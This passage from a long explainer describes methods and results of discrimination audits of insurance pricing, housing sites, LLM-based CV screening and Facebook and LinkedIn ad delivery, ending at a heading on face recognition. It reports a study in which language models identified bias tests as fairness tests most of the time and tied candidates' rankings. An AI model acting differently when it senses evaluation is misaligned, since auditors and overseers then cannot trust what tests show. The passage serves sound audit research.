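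*Pricing risk* (Byrne, 2024) found the same pattern in nearly 40,000 quotes from ten insurers in Ireland. Names made no significant difference, but prices were higher in more ethnically diverse areas. Prices also rose with crime, deprivation and fatal accidents. Byrne used 20 locations, too few to separate ethnicity from the other differences between areas with much confidence.

Changing a customer's postcode changes the risk as well as the customer's likely ethnicity, so the auditor needs to know how much insurers pay out in each area. ProPublica and the magazine Consumer Reports had this data when they investigated car insurance in California, Illinois, Texas and Missouri in 2017. They compared premiums with the average amount that insurers paid out per car in each postcode. This resembles a calibration test, because it checks whether a given premium corresponds to the same expected cost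 in every kind of neighbourhood. Eticas Foundation's *Car Insurance algorithms discriminate against minorities* recounts that residents of minority neighbourhoods paid more than people in mostly white neighbourhoods with similar risks. For some large insurers, the difference was as much as 30 percent.

The industry replied that insurers do not collect information about race, which rules out using it directly but not using a proxy for it. A stronger objection is that average payouts cover every company's customers in an area, while a quote comes from one company for one kind of driver. A company whose own customers in that area were unusually costly could have good reason to charge more. It would be surprising if this were true of many companies and always in minority areas, but only the insurers have the records to check.

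Earlier American studies had produced conflicting results. Fabris and colleagues cite a 1998 analysis of insurers' profits in Missouri that found no racial discrimination. They also cite a 2007 study that collected 836 quotes, changing only the postcode. The quoted premiums were higher in areas with more poor or Black residents, even after accounting for risk.

### Housing sites and invented browsing histories

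A housing website usually has no field for race and may never receive a visitor's name, but it can still personalize its results using records of what the visitor has browsed. *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets* (2020), by Asplund, Eslami and colleagues, therefore gave simulated users browsing histories. Automated browsers visited websites associated with a particular race or sex, then went to large property sites. The order of the recommended homes differed by the simulated user's sex, and the housing advertisements each user received varied by race.

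This kind of test is harder to interpret than one that changes only the birthplace on a form. Two browsing histories differ in dozens of visits, any of which might have affected the recommendations, and the result doesn't show which ones did. The researchers were looking for what EU law calls indirect discrimination, so they did not need to show that a site had inferred anyone's sex.

### 361,000 CVs scored by GPT-3.5

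An auditor can test a language model without building up a browsing history, by pasting a CV into a prompt and asking the model to assess it. In the best-known test of this kind, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues downloaded 1,250 real CVs for each of 20 entry-level jobs. They drew work experience, education and skills at random from these to build about 361,000 invented CVs for applicants in five US states. They gave each applicant a random name typical of a Black woman, a white woman, a Black man or a white man.

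The researchers relied on random assignment, rather than matched pairs of CVs, to make the four groups equally qualified on average, and used a regression to adjust for any remaining differences. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 only the job title and the CV, and asked for a score from 0 to 100.

| Applicant | Score compared with white men | Change in chance of scoring 80 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 | +1.7 percentage points |
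| White women | +0.223 | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.303 | −1.4 percentage points |

All three score differences were statistically significant. They persisted when the researchers replaced the job title with a full job advertisement, with or without an equal-opportunity statement.

The model scored Black women above white women but Black men below white men. A comparison by race alone would have hidden most of this, because Black applicants as a whole scored only 0.074 points below white applicants.

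GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so a difference of a third of a point out of 100 in the average can mean that some people move from 75 to 80. About 35 percent of applicants scored at least 80. If an employer hired all of them, the figures imply selection rates of roughly 33 percent for Black men and 36 percent for Black women. The impact ratio would be about 0.91, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

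For the version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, An and colleagues added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. They estimated that the biases changed hiring chances by 1 to 3 percentage points. All five models scored women higher than men. The evidence about Black men is less clear. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), the researchers' own summary, first reports that most of the models penalized Black men and later that all five did. The researchers also estimate that the biases could affect 150,000 Black men in the United States, but they extrapolated that figure from GPT-3.5's scores and an assumed cutoff of 80.

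### Newer models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They used about 6,000 real job advertisements and 24,024 pairs of profiles, identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name. They asked each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

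GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names. It accepted only the white candidate in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, though two of those results are not significant under a stricter standard that accounts for testing 14 models. The gap in favour of Black names was largest for Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B, at 3.01 points, and smaller for DeepSeek-V3.1 (1.04), Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.70) and GPT-4o-mini (0.61). GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap.

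The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the 12 other models tested favoured women, Claude 3 Haiku by as much as 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to correct bias first overshot and then became more balanced. They may be right, but one model from 2023 is weak evidence for a claim about generations of models.

Vohra and Ravikiran's more recent test covered two models with public weights, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3, and three closed ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients, changing only the name. Each model rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them with a yes or no, and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 comparisons of race or sex was statistically significant after correction for the number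 of tests. The models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than white ones. In the yes-or-no test, the acceptance rate was 56 percent, and the difference between the two groups was 0.2 percentage points.

A result like this is useful only if the test could have found a bias. To check, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial bias to some of the rankings. When they added an effect of 0.50 standard deviations, they measured 0.48, but they could not reliably detect effects of 0.10 or less. For job applicants, additional data let them rule out a ranking penalty for Black names of more than 0.052 places. They could not rule out a penalty of that size for borrowers or patients.

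An employer may also use a language model only to summarize CVs, leaving the decision to a person or another program. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million such summaries by four models. Changing the candidate's name barely altered the facts in a summary, but it affected how favourably some summaries described the candidate, mainly in the most extreme cases. In a simulated hiring process, these changes made decisions less stable without consistently favouring one group. An audit that compares only group averages could miss this, just as a median of zero hid the effect of sex on Italian insurance prices.

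### Why the studies disagree

The choice of model explains only part of the disagreement. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women, while Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men. They may have used different versions, but results conflict even when the version is the same. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two studies of one dated release of GPT-3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias in how it screened CVs. The other found neither, but it did find discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation.

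Results also depend on the task. An and colleagues asked for a score, while Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no. A model can give one group a higher average score and still reject more of its members if the extra points go to members already far above the cutoff. Vohra and Ravikiran cite a study in which models favoured some groups when comparing job candidates but penalized the same groups when setting salaries. They also describe research on charitable aid in which models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking applicants side by side. Their own experiment did not reproduce that reversal for jobs, loans or medical care.

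The order in which candidates are listed can also affect their ranking. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places, at least as much as any effect of race or sex in their rankings. An auditor who always listed the white candidate first would mistake this effect for racial bias. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) studied the effects of gender and list order by having models choose between candidates. The models preferred women in every occupation tested, although the difference for carpenters could have been due to chance. Larger models were no less biased than smaller ones.

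Some screening software uses an embedding model, which converts each document into a list of numbers, and ranks CVs by how close their numbers are to those of the job advertisement. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found that such models favoured white names by a statistically significant margin in 85.1 percent of their tests. This figure doesn't measure how large the gaps were. Developers train chat models to avoid offensive or discriminatory answers, which may be why embedding models and chat models so often favour different groups.

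Finally, studies can seem to disagree only because their sample sizes are very different. Gao and colleagues tested the same Qwen model as Vohra and Ravikiran and found a gap of 1.04 points in favour of Black names. With 24,024 pairs per model, they could detect a gap that a smaller study that analysed several models together might miss.

Gaps in percentage points can also mislead. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment with human employers, a gap of 3.2 points meant 50 percent more callbacks for white names, because employers called back few applicants. In Vohra and Ravikiran's test, where the acceptance rate was 56 percent, the same gap would mean only about 6 percent more acceptances.

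The evidence suggests that applicants' names have small average effects in current chat models, more often favouring women and Black applicants than disadvantaging them. An employer can't safely assume that this holds for a particular model and prompt.

### A model is not a hiring product

Few of these tests examined software that an employer can buy. A vendor that builds a hiring product on a language model writes its own instructions, decides which parts of the CV the model sees, and turns the model's output into a score or a shortlist. It may remove names, add other tests, or replace the model without telling anyone. Any of these choices could create, remove or reverse a gap between groups. The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024), a summary of Wilson and Caliskan's study, acknowledges that outsiders can only approximate companies' hiring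 systems.

Removing names would make a product pass every name-based test described here, but it might not hide applicants' demographic identity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which nine openly available models inferred it from the wording of CVs without names. Bias by education can also remain. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) found less bias by race and sex in recent models, but still significant bias by educational background.

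A test of the general model costs little and can still show a vendor or an employer where to look. But the auditor has to submit applications to the product itself to learn how it treats people. This is possible when the public can sign up, and much harder when only employers can use the product. *Examining potential gender bias in automated-job alerts in the Spanish market* registered eight matched CVs on the Spanish job site InfoJobs in 2019 and spent 28 days comparing the occupations, salaries and contracts in the alerts each received. The study didn't apply for any jobs, so it took up no employer's time.

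### Objections to changing one attribute

A name can suggest a poor family as well as a Black one, so a gap in results between names may reflect class. Auditors reduce this problem by choosing many names based on surveys of how people perceive them. They can also give both applicants the same school and neighbourhood, so that the name adds less information about class. Vohra and Ravikiran used 40 pairs of first and last names from a database of such perceptions and still could not fully separate race from class. The Italian audits avoid this problem because birthplace is a field on the form. Even where class explains a gap, an algorithm that marks down names common among Black people still puts Black applicants at a disadvantage.

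James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a more technical problem in the 1990s, when researchers were sending live testers to employers. Even if two groups are equally able on average, ability that a CV doesn't show may vary more in one group than in the other, so which group an employer prefers can depend on how strong the auditor makes the CVs. Suppose this unseen part of ability follows a bell curve with an average of zero in both groups, but a standard deviation of 10 points in group A and 20 in group B. If every CV suggests an ability 10 points below what an employer wants, 16 percent of group A and 31 percent of group B will be good enough, so the employer prefers group B. If every CV suggests an ability 10 points above the requirement, the figures are 84 and 69 percent, and the same employer prefers group A.

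The auditor could therefore find bias in either direction, or none, depending on how strong the CVs are. The best protection is to vary the CVs' quality and check whether the gap persists, which is easier in studies of language models than in studies of human employers. An and colleagues drew qualifications from real CVs, and Vohra and Ravikiran mixed four levels of quality in their disguised rankings. The objection is also weaker when the question is whether the algorithm treats people differently, because an employer who rejects someone based on a belief about how much their group varies has still used group membership. Heckman and Siegelman's argument mainly limits what an auditor can say about why a gap exists and whether it would appear with other applicants.

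The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann rejects the idea of switching race while keeping everything else the same. In a 2019 article in the *Northwestern University Law Review*, she argues that race is a social category, not a separate trait added to an otherwise complete person. It consists partly of how institutions treat people and what others take their appearance, schools and neighbourhoods to mean, so an auditor who holds all of those constant removes much of what race is. Deciding which differences to hold constant also requires a moral judgement about what people may fairly be judged on, which auditors cannot derive from statistics.

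A paired test can still be valid despite this criticism if the auditor makes a narrower claim. Fabris and colleagues didn't need a theory of ethnicity to show that the birthplace field changed the price, and the regulator had already decided that birthplace shouldn't affect it. The criticism is much more damaging to the conclusion that an algorithm is free of racial bias because names make no difference. In England, names had no significant effect on prices, but postcodes changed them by hundreds of pounds.

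Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, try to test the whole concept of gender instead of one word. They identify a pattern in a language model's internal calculations that corresponds to gender, including its stereotyped associations. They then strengthen or reverse that pattern while the model assesses an applicant, and see whether the decision changes. In simulated decisions about court cases, credit, college admissions and medical diagnosis, they found that the results depended substantially on protected characteristics, even where changing words had shown little or no effect. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders rarely have for commercial products. It also tests the model's response to an artificial change, which may be larger than any difference between two real applications.

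### Profiles that nobody would submit

All these tests also depend on the algorithm treating invented people as it would real ones. An and colleagues used a standard format with only work experience, education and skills, and Gao and colleagues supplied each candidate as a block of structured data. Real CVs contain hobbies, gaps, spelling mistakes and personal writing styles, any of which might affect a decision more than a name does, or reveal the same information as the name.

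Language models can often identify a test, which complicates auditing them. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under names of different races and later asked an open-ended question about the purpose of the request. The models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. They ranked the four applicants equally every time, but they also did so when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The ties may therefore reflect only the identical text, and they don't show how the models would rank different people. When the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, the models described it as a fairness test only 2 percent of the time.

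An auditor who disguises the test this way can't use exact pairs within each request and has to balance names and qualifications across many requests instead. Auditors can also start from text that real people wrote. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, criticize hand-written test sentences as unrealistic and used about 50,000 existing biographies to test how well GPT-4.1-mini identified people's professions. Each biography came with its subject's actual profession, so they could count the model's mistakes.

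## Experiments on who is shown an advertisement

Auditors can test an advertising platform by placing an advertisement for a job or a home and recording which people the platform shows it to. In a CV audit, by contrast, they send invented applicants to an algorithm and record its decisions. An audit of hiring decisions would miss people who never applied because they never saw the advertisement.

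### Arrest records and well-paid jobs

The earliest experiments measured advertisements that other companies had placed. *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) examined advertisements for Instant Checkmate, which sells public records. A search for someone's full name could bring up an advertisement with neutral wording or one suggesting that the person had an arrest record. A search for "Latanya Sweeney" brought up one suggesting an arrest, although the company had no arrest record under that name.

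Sweeney compiled 63 first names that are much more common among either Black or white people, partly from Bertrand and Mullainathan's CV experiment. The advertisements appeared only when a search matched a first and last name together, so Sweeney looked online for real people with those first names and searched for their 2,184 full names on two websites where Google placed the advertisements.

Searches for names such as DeShawn, Darnell and Jermaine brought up an advertisement suggesting an arrest 81 to 86 percent of the time on one site and 92 to 95 percent on the other. For names such as Geoffrey, Jill and Emma, the ranges were 23 to 29 percent and 0 to 60 percent. Dustin, a mostly white name, was an exception, at 81 percent or more on both sites. Overall, on the site with more advertising, a Black-identifying name was 25 percent more likely than a white-identifying one to bring up an arrest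 advertisement, a much smaller difference than that between most of the names above.

Instant Checkmate said it had given Google the same ad text for groups of surnames, regardless of first name. If so, the difference arose inside Google's system, but Sweeney had no way to check.

Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, used a program called AdFisher to simulate people. AdFisher opened many automated browsers and set the gender to male in some and female in others on the page where Google lets users edit their advertising profile. All the browsers then visited websites about employment, and AdFisher recorded the advertisements each one received.

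The researchers trained a model on some of the browsers to predict the sex setting from the advertisements, then tested it on the rest, so they did not have to decide in advance which advertisements to count. If the model predicted the setting better than chance, the two groups had received different advertisements, and the advertisements most useful for the prediction showed how they differed. The "male" browsers more often received advertisements from a career-coaching agency that promised large salaries.

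Datta and colleagues could not determine who was responsible. The agency might have asked Google to show the ad to men, Google's system might have predicted that men were more likely to click, or other advertisers might have outbid the agency for ad space shown to women.

### Targeting and delivery

To separate these causes, an auditor has to distinguish targeting from delivery. Targeting is the advertiser's choice of audience, for example by age, location or interests, or by uploading a list of named people. Delivery is the platform's choice of which members of that audience see the advertisement.

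Whenever the platform has a free slot to show a user, it runs an automatic auction among the advertisers whose audience includes that user. On Facebook and Meta's other platforms, the advertisement with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely someone is to click, or to do whatever else the advertiser wants. If the system predicts that men are twice as likely as women to click on an advertisement for lumberjacks, then, leaving aside the quality score, a bid to show it to a man counts for twice as much as the same bid to show it to a woman. Advertisers generally set a budget and let Meta choose each bid, so Meta controls every term in the formula.

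Early criticism focused on how advertisers targeted users. In 2016 ProPublica journalists bought housing advertisements that excluded users with certain "ethnic affinities". To settle several lawsuits, Facebook agreed in 2019 to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, sex or ZIP code. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development sued the company that year, and also blamed its delivery system. Facebook replied that the department had no evidence of this. In a separate case, it argued that its advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) describe these disputes in *Discrimination through optimization* and report experiments that supplied the missing evidence.

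### One budget, one audience

As Facebook customers, the researchers spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements. An early test showed that the budgets had to match, because budget alone changed who saw an advertisement. They ran the same advertisement for the same audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. At very low budgets, more than 55 percent of viewers were men, compared with less than 45 percent at high budgets. This is probably because other advertisers pay more to reach women, so a small budget loses more of those auctions.

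In later comparisons, Ali and colleagues ran the advertisements at the same time, with equal budgets and equivalent audiences, so that competition from other advertisers and differences in who was online affected all of them alike. If one advertisement reaches an audience that is 60 percent women and another reaches one that is 40 percent women under these conditions, the gap must come from how the platform treats the two. The 60 percent figure alone would not show this, because more women may have been online.

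An advertisement's content strongly affected whether men or women saw it. The audience for a bodybuilding advertisement was more than 75 percent men, and the audience for a cosmetics advertisement was more than 90 percent women. When the researchers removed the text and pictures, leaving only the link, the audiences were 48 and 40 percent men, respectively. The pictures caused most of the gap. When the researchers swapped the pictures after six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, although neither men nor women had significantly changed how often they clicked.

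This suggested that Facebook's software was classifying the pictures itself instead of waiting to see who clicked. To test this, the researchers made pictures 98 percent transparent, so that the file still contained the image but viewers saw only a blank white square and could not react to it. Among US adults, the audience was about 60 percent men for stereotypically masculine pictures and about 45 percent men for stereotypically feminine ones, whether or not the pictures were visible.

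### Inferring race from region

Facebook tells advertisers the sex and region of the people who saw an advertisement, but not their race. Ali and colleagues worked around this with voter records from North Carolina, which list each voter's race. They uploaded lists in which everyone from a given region was of the same race:

| | Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham | Charlotte, Greensboro and two other regions |
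|---|---|---|
| List A | 400,000 white voters | 400,000 Black voters |
| List B | 400,000 Black voters | 400,000 white voters |

With list A, a viewer in Raleigh counts as white and a viewer in Charlotte as Black. Running the same advertisement on both lists cancels out differences between the regions. About 10 percent of the people reached were outside all these regions, perhaps because they had moved or were travelling, and the researchers could not infer their race.

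The researchers advertised 11 kinds of job, each with five different photographs. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90 percent male and 72 percent white for lumber jobs, 85 percent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 percent Black for taxi driver jobs. Most of the differences between jobs remained statistically significant after a correction for the 55 possible comparisons between pairs of jobs.

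The audience for housing advertisements ranged from about 51 percent Black for cheap houses for sale to more than 72 percent Black for luxury rentals. A control advertisement unrelated to housing also reached an audience that was roughly 72 percent Black. The advertisements for cheap houses therefore stand out for reaching so many white people, which few would have guessed from stereotypes. The audiences for the housing advertisements differed little by sex.

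The evidence on race is stronger for housing than for jobs. The researchers ran each housing advertisement on both lists, but they ran the job advertisements on a single larger list in which all the white voters lived in one set of regions and all the Black voters in another. If people around Raleigh were more interested in lumber jobs for some local reason, that would appear in the results as a racial difference. The results by sex don't have this problem, because Facebook reports sex directly.

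Facebook could also defend the job results by arguing that if more men than women are qualified to be lumberjacks, a system that looks for suitable applicants will find more men.

### Two employers, one set of qualifications

US employment law lets employers prefer people with the qualifications a job requires. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) therefore compared ads for jobs that need similar qualifications, at companies or in industries with different proportions of women.

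| Job | Employer expected to attract more men | Employer expected to attract more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (more than half of drivers are women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff are women) | Netflix (35% of technical staff are women) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% women in car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% women in jewellery stores) |

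If the platform considered only qualifications, women should make up about the same share of the people shown each advertisement in a pair. If it had learned from who already works at each company, that share should be higher for the Instacart advertisement than for the one for Domino's. The researchers used neutral wording and images, such as company logos, and ran each pair on three audiences on both Facebook and LinkedIn.

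On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant gap. As predicted, the advertisement for the employer or industry with more women reached an audience with a larger share of women. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine gaps was significant, and only barely. That result means little, because nine independent tests at the 5 percent level would produce at least one false alarm 37 percent of the time.

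The LinkedIn samples, however, were too small to rule out discrimination. LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' sex, so the researchers inferred it from their county, using lists like those in the earlier study. LinkedIn also hides counties with very few viewers, so the sex of about a third or more of the viewers was unknown. In one comparison of ads for delivery drivers, women made up 49 percent of the Domino's ad's viewers whose sex could be inferred, and 54 percent of Instacart's. With about 900 viewers in total, the gap would have had to exceed 6.5 percentage points to be statistically significant.

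Facebook could also argue that it was only following the advertiser's instructions, since the researchers had asked it to find people likely to apply. They repeated the Facebook experiment, this time asking the platform to reach as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but at least two of the three comparisons for each job were still significant. The advertiser's objective therefore explains at most part of the difference.

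The design rules out differences in qualifications as an explanation, but not differences in interest. Women may be more likely than men to click on an Instacart advertisement, in which case Facebook's predictions were accurate. Imana and colleagues argue that the law makes an exception for qualifications but not for predicted clicks, though they acknowledge that it is unclear whether the law applies to advertising platforms.

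### Which college advertises to whom

The same approach works for race if an auditor can find similar opportunities that have historically drawn different proportions of each racial group. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) applied it to American colleges in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*. Black students make up 25 percent of enrolment at for-profit colleges and 14 percent at public ones. Critics have accused for-profit colleges of targeting racial minorities for recruitment, and research has linked attending one to lower earnings and more loan defaults. Showing advertisements for these colleges to more Black people may therefore harm them, whereas with job advertisements the harm comes from reaching fewer Black people.

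The researchers paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones. All offered online degrees and admitted about half of their applicants or more. One pair was Strayer University, where 79 percent of students are Black, and Colorado State University, where 7 percent are. Each audience contained 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters from North Carolina. The researchers ran every comparison twice, swapping the regions the second time.

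With neutral images of campuses or logos, the for-profit college's advertisement reached a larger share of Black people in all six comparisons, and the difference was significant in five. The researchers then used images from the colleges' own advertising, with a Black face for each for-profit college and a white face for each public one, as was typical. The gap grew for every pair. For Strayer and Colorado State, the gap was 7 percentage points in one comparison with neutral images and 11 points in another with the colleges' own images.

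They also tested three private universities that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. The audience for DeVry University's advertisement was 52 percent Black, compared with 44 percent for Colorado State's. If each advertisement had reached 1,500 people, the *z*-test used on the pymetrics data would give a *z* of 4.4, above the study's threshold of 1.64. The difference was significant for two of the three universities.

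Differences in qualifications are unlikely to explain these gaps, since the colleges are not very selective. Familiarity might explain them, if more Black users had heard of the for-profit colleges or had friends who attended them. The researchers reduced this problem by advertising in a state with no particular connection to any of the colleges, but they could not remove it. A system that learns from past clicks would also carry forward the effects of any earlier recruitment aimed at Black people, even if a college now wanted a balanced audience.

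### When the auditor has to guess race

Only a few US states publish voter records that include race. Elsewhere, an auditor can estimate race from surnames and postcodes, but the errors make a real racial gap in ad delivery look smaller. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, measured these errors on a sample of 100,000 North Carolina voters. The method assigned people to a race if it estimated a probability above 50 percent that they belonged to it. Of the people it labelled Black, 47 percent were white and 3 percent were neither Black nor white. Of those it labelled white, 14 percent were Black.

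The effect on an audit follows from these numbers. Suppose an advertisement reaches 8 percent of Black people and 5 percent of everyone else in the audience. The gap the auditor measures is:

measured gap = true gap × (Black share of those labelled Black − Black share of those labelled white)

The Black shares are about 50 and 14 percent, so a true gap of 3 percentage points appears as a gap of about 1 point, which a small experiment could easily miss.

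Facebook gives advertisers only totals, so an auditor can't correct the race labels person by person. The researchers use the labels' known error rates to estimate how many Black and white people saw each advertisement, then run the usual significance test on the corrected numbers. In simulations, this method detected gaps that the uncorrected test missed, especially with audiences of 10,000.

Imana and colleagues have not tried the correction on real advertisements. Scaling a measured gap back up also scales up random noise, but the significance test treats the corrected counts as if the auditor had observed them directly. The method could therefore report a gap where none exists. The researchers acknowledge that they model only the average error and leave its variation to future work. A simpler remedy is a stricter cutoff for assigning race. Raising it from 50 to 70 percent cut the share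 of people labelled Black who were white from 47 to 38 percent, but it also excluded more people from the audience.

### The 2022 settlement and Meta's remedy

The 2019 experiments became a starting point for a US Justice Department lawsuit against Meta, which the company settled in 2022. The settlement required Meta to build a system that brings the mix of people who see a housing advertisement closer to the mix of people who could have seen it (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*). Meta began using this system, called the Variance Reduction System, for housing advertisements in January 2023 and voluntarily extended it to job and credit advertisements later that year.

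The system counts impressions, meaning the number of times an advertisement appears on someone's screen. For each group, the eligible ratio is its share of all the impressions that the advertiser's chosen audience received from any advertiser in the previous 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of impressions for the advertisement in question. Adding up the differences over all groups and halving the total gives the variance:

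variance = ½ × sum of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose women account for 55 percent of the audience's recent impressions but 70 percent of those for a particular advertisement. The differences are 15 percentage points for women and 15 for men, so the variance is 15 percent. Meta's system then adjusts the advertiser's bids to win more auctions for men or fewer for women. It takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes. The part that adjusts the bids receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's race or sex.

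The settlement requires the variance by sex to be no more than 10 percent for 91.7 percent of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 impressions. The same limit applies to the variance by estimated race for 81 percent of them. The limit is lenient. If men and women had equal eligible ratios, an advertisement with 60 percent of its impressions going to women would just pass, though its impact ratio of 0.67 would fail the four-fifths rule if that rule applied to advertising.

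Imana and colleagues identify other gaps in the terms. The targets are based on impressions rather than people, so an advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times counts as balanced. The targets also give a small advertisement the same weight as a large one. In a sample of 32,867 political advertisements on Meta's platforms, the largest 19 percent accounted for 78.9 percent of impressions. If housing advertisements follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. The researchers have no evidence that Meta does this, but they recommend that the external reviewer check.

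Meta pays the reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent, and sends it totals for each advertisement every four months. Guidehouse recalculates the variance and compares it with the targets. It can confirm Meta's arithmetic but has little means of checking the totals themselves, because it places no advertisements of its own and cannot see Meta's internal data.

### An outside test of the remedy

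Imana and colleagues tested the system by buying the same advertisement twice, once with the housing label that activates it and once without. They used advertisements that were not for housing, such as ones for a hair product and golf, because Meta requires the label on real housing advertisements. They ran 36 comparisons, half measuring race and half measuring sex.

Without the label, the variance by race exceeded 10 percent in all 18 comparisons. With it, the variance fell below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15. The variance by sex needed less correction, since it was already below 5 percent in 15 of 18 comparisons.

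The test is partly circular because the researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios and estimated them by averaging the results of the labelled advertisements. Unsurprisingly, those advertisements were close to the average. The figures show that the system pushes different advertisements towards a similar racial mix, but not that this is the mix the settlement requires.

The results for the hair product are easier to interpret because they don't depend on that estimate. Without a label, Black people made up 60 to 65 percent of its audience. With the housing label, they made up 43 to 44 percent. With a job or credit label, they made up 55 to 60 percent, not much lower than with no label. The test used a single advertisement, repeated on three audiences, but it suggests that Meta's voluntary version for jobs and credit is considerably weaker than the one the settlement requires for housing.

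On average, advertisements with the housing label also reached 9.8 percent fewer people for the same budget, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12 percent more. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement, so the system narrowed the gap partly by showing it to fewer people overall.

This loss of reach seems avoidable. The researchers split $20 equally among separate campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In most comparisons, this reached more people from every group than a single $20 campaign with the housing label. Ordinary advertisers can't easily copy this, because Meta doesn't let them target by race and few know the race of the people on their lists. But Meta already estimates race for its own system and could split the budget for them.

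### Job advertisements in Europe

The campaign group Global Witness ran tests in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa. It took real vacancies from the job site Indeed and paid to advertise them on Facebook with neutral pictures and wording, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 interview with Berty Bannor of the Dutch women's rights organization Bureau Clara Wichmann. theHRDIRECTOR's *International NGO alleges Facebook is using discriminatory algorithms to promote job adverts* gives some of the results:

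| Job advertised | Who saw it |
|---|---|
| Mechanic | 96% men |
| Pilot | 75% men |
| Psychologist | 77% women |
| Nursery nurse | 95% women |

Like those of Ali and colleagues, these tests compare jobs that need different qualifications. Meta could say that more men are trained as mechanics, but a difference in training would not explain the results for pizza and grocery drivers. Still, the gaps are very large given that Global Witness did not target the advertisements at either sex.

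Global Witness, Bureau Clara Wichmann and the French group Fondation des Femmes used the results in four complaints to human rights and data protection authorities in the Netherlands and France (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). In a ruling on 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook showed "typically female professions" mainly to women and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm to prevent this (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). The institute classed this as indirect discrimination under Dutch equal treatment law, according to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira.

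The institute faulted Meta Platforms Ireland, which manages Facebook advertising in Europe, for failing to show that the algorithm did not discriminate, according to the broadcaster KVIA. It did not require the complainants to show how the algorithm worked. This matters to outside auditors because they can measure a gap in who sees an ad from the advertiser's side but can rarely find its cause.

France's Défenseur des droits, the public body that handles discrimination complaints, similarly ruled that Facebook's system for distributing job advertisements treats users differently because of their sex and is indirect discrimination, according to HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. It gave Meta three months to introduce measures to stop the discrimination. The version of the Variance Reduction System that Meta applies to American job advertisements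 might not be enough, since it barely changed who saw the hair product. Meta rejected the ruling, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*.

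## Labelled test sets for face and speech recognition

A program that analyses photographs or transcribes recordings gives answers that are right or wrong, whereas nobody can say exactly who should have seen a job advertisement. The auditor collects photographs or recordings, labels each with the right answer and the person's group, submits the same set to several products, and compares their error rates by group.

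The auditor also chooses how many people from each group to include, and a product's average score depends heavily on that choice.

### Gender Shades

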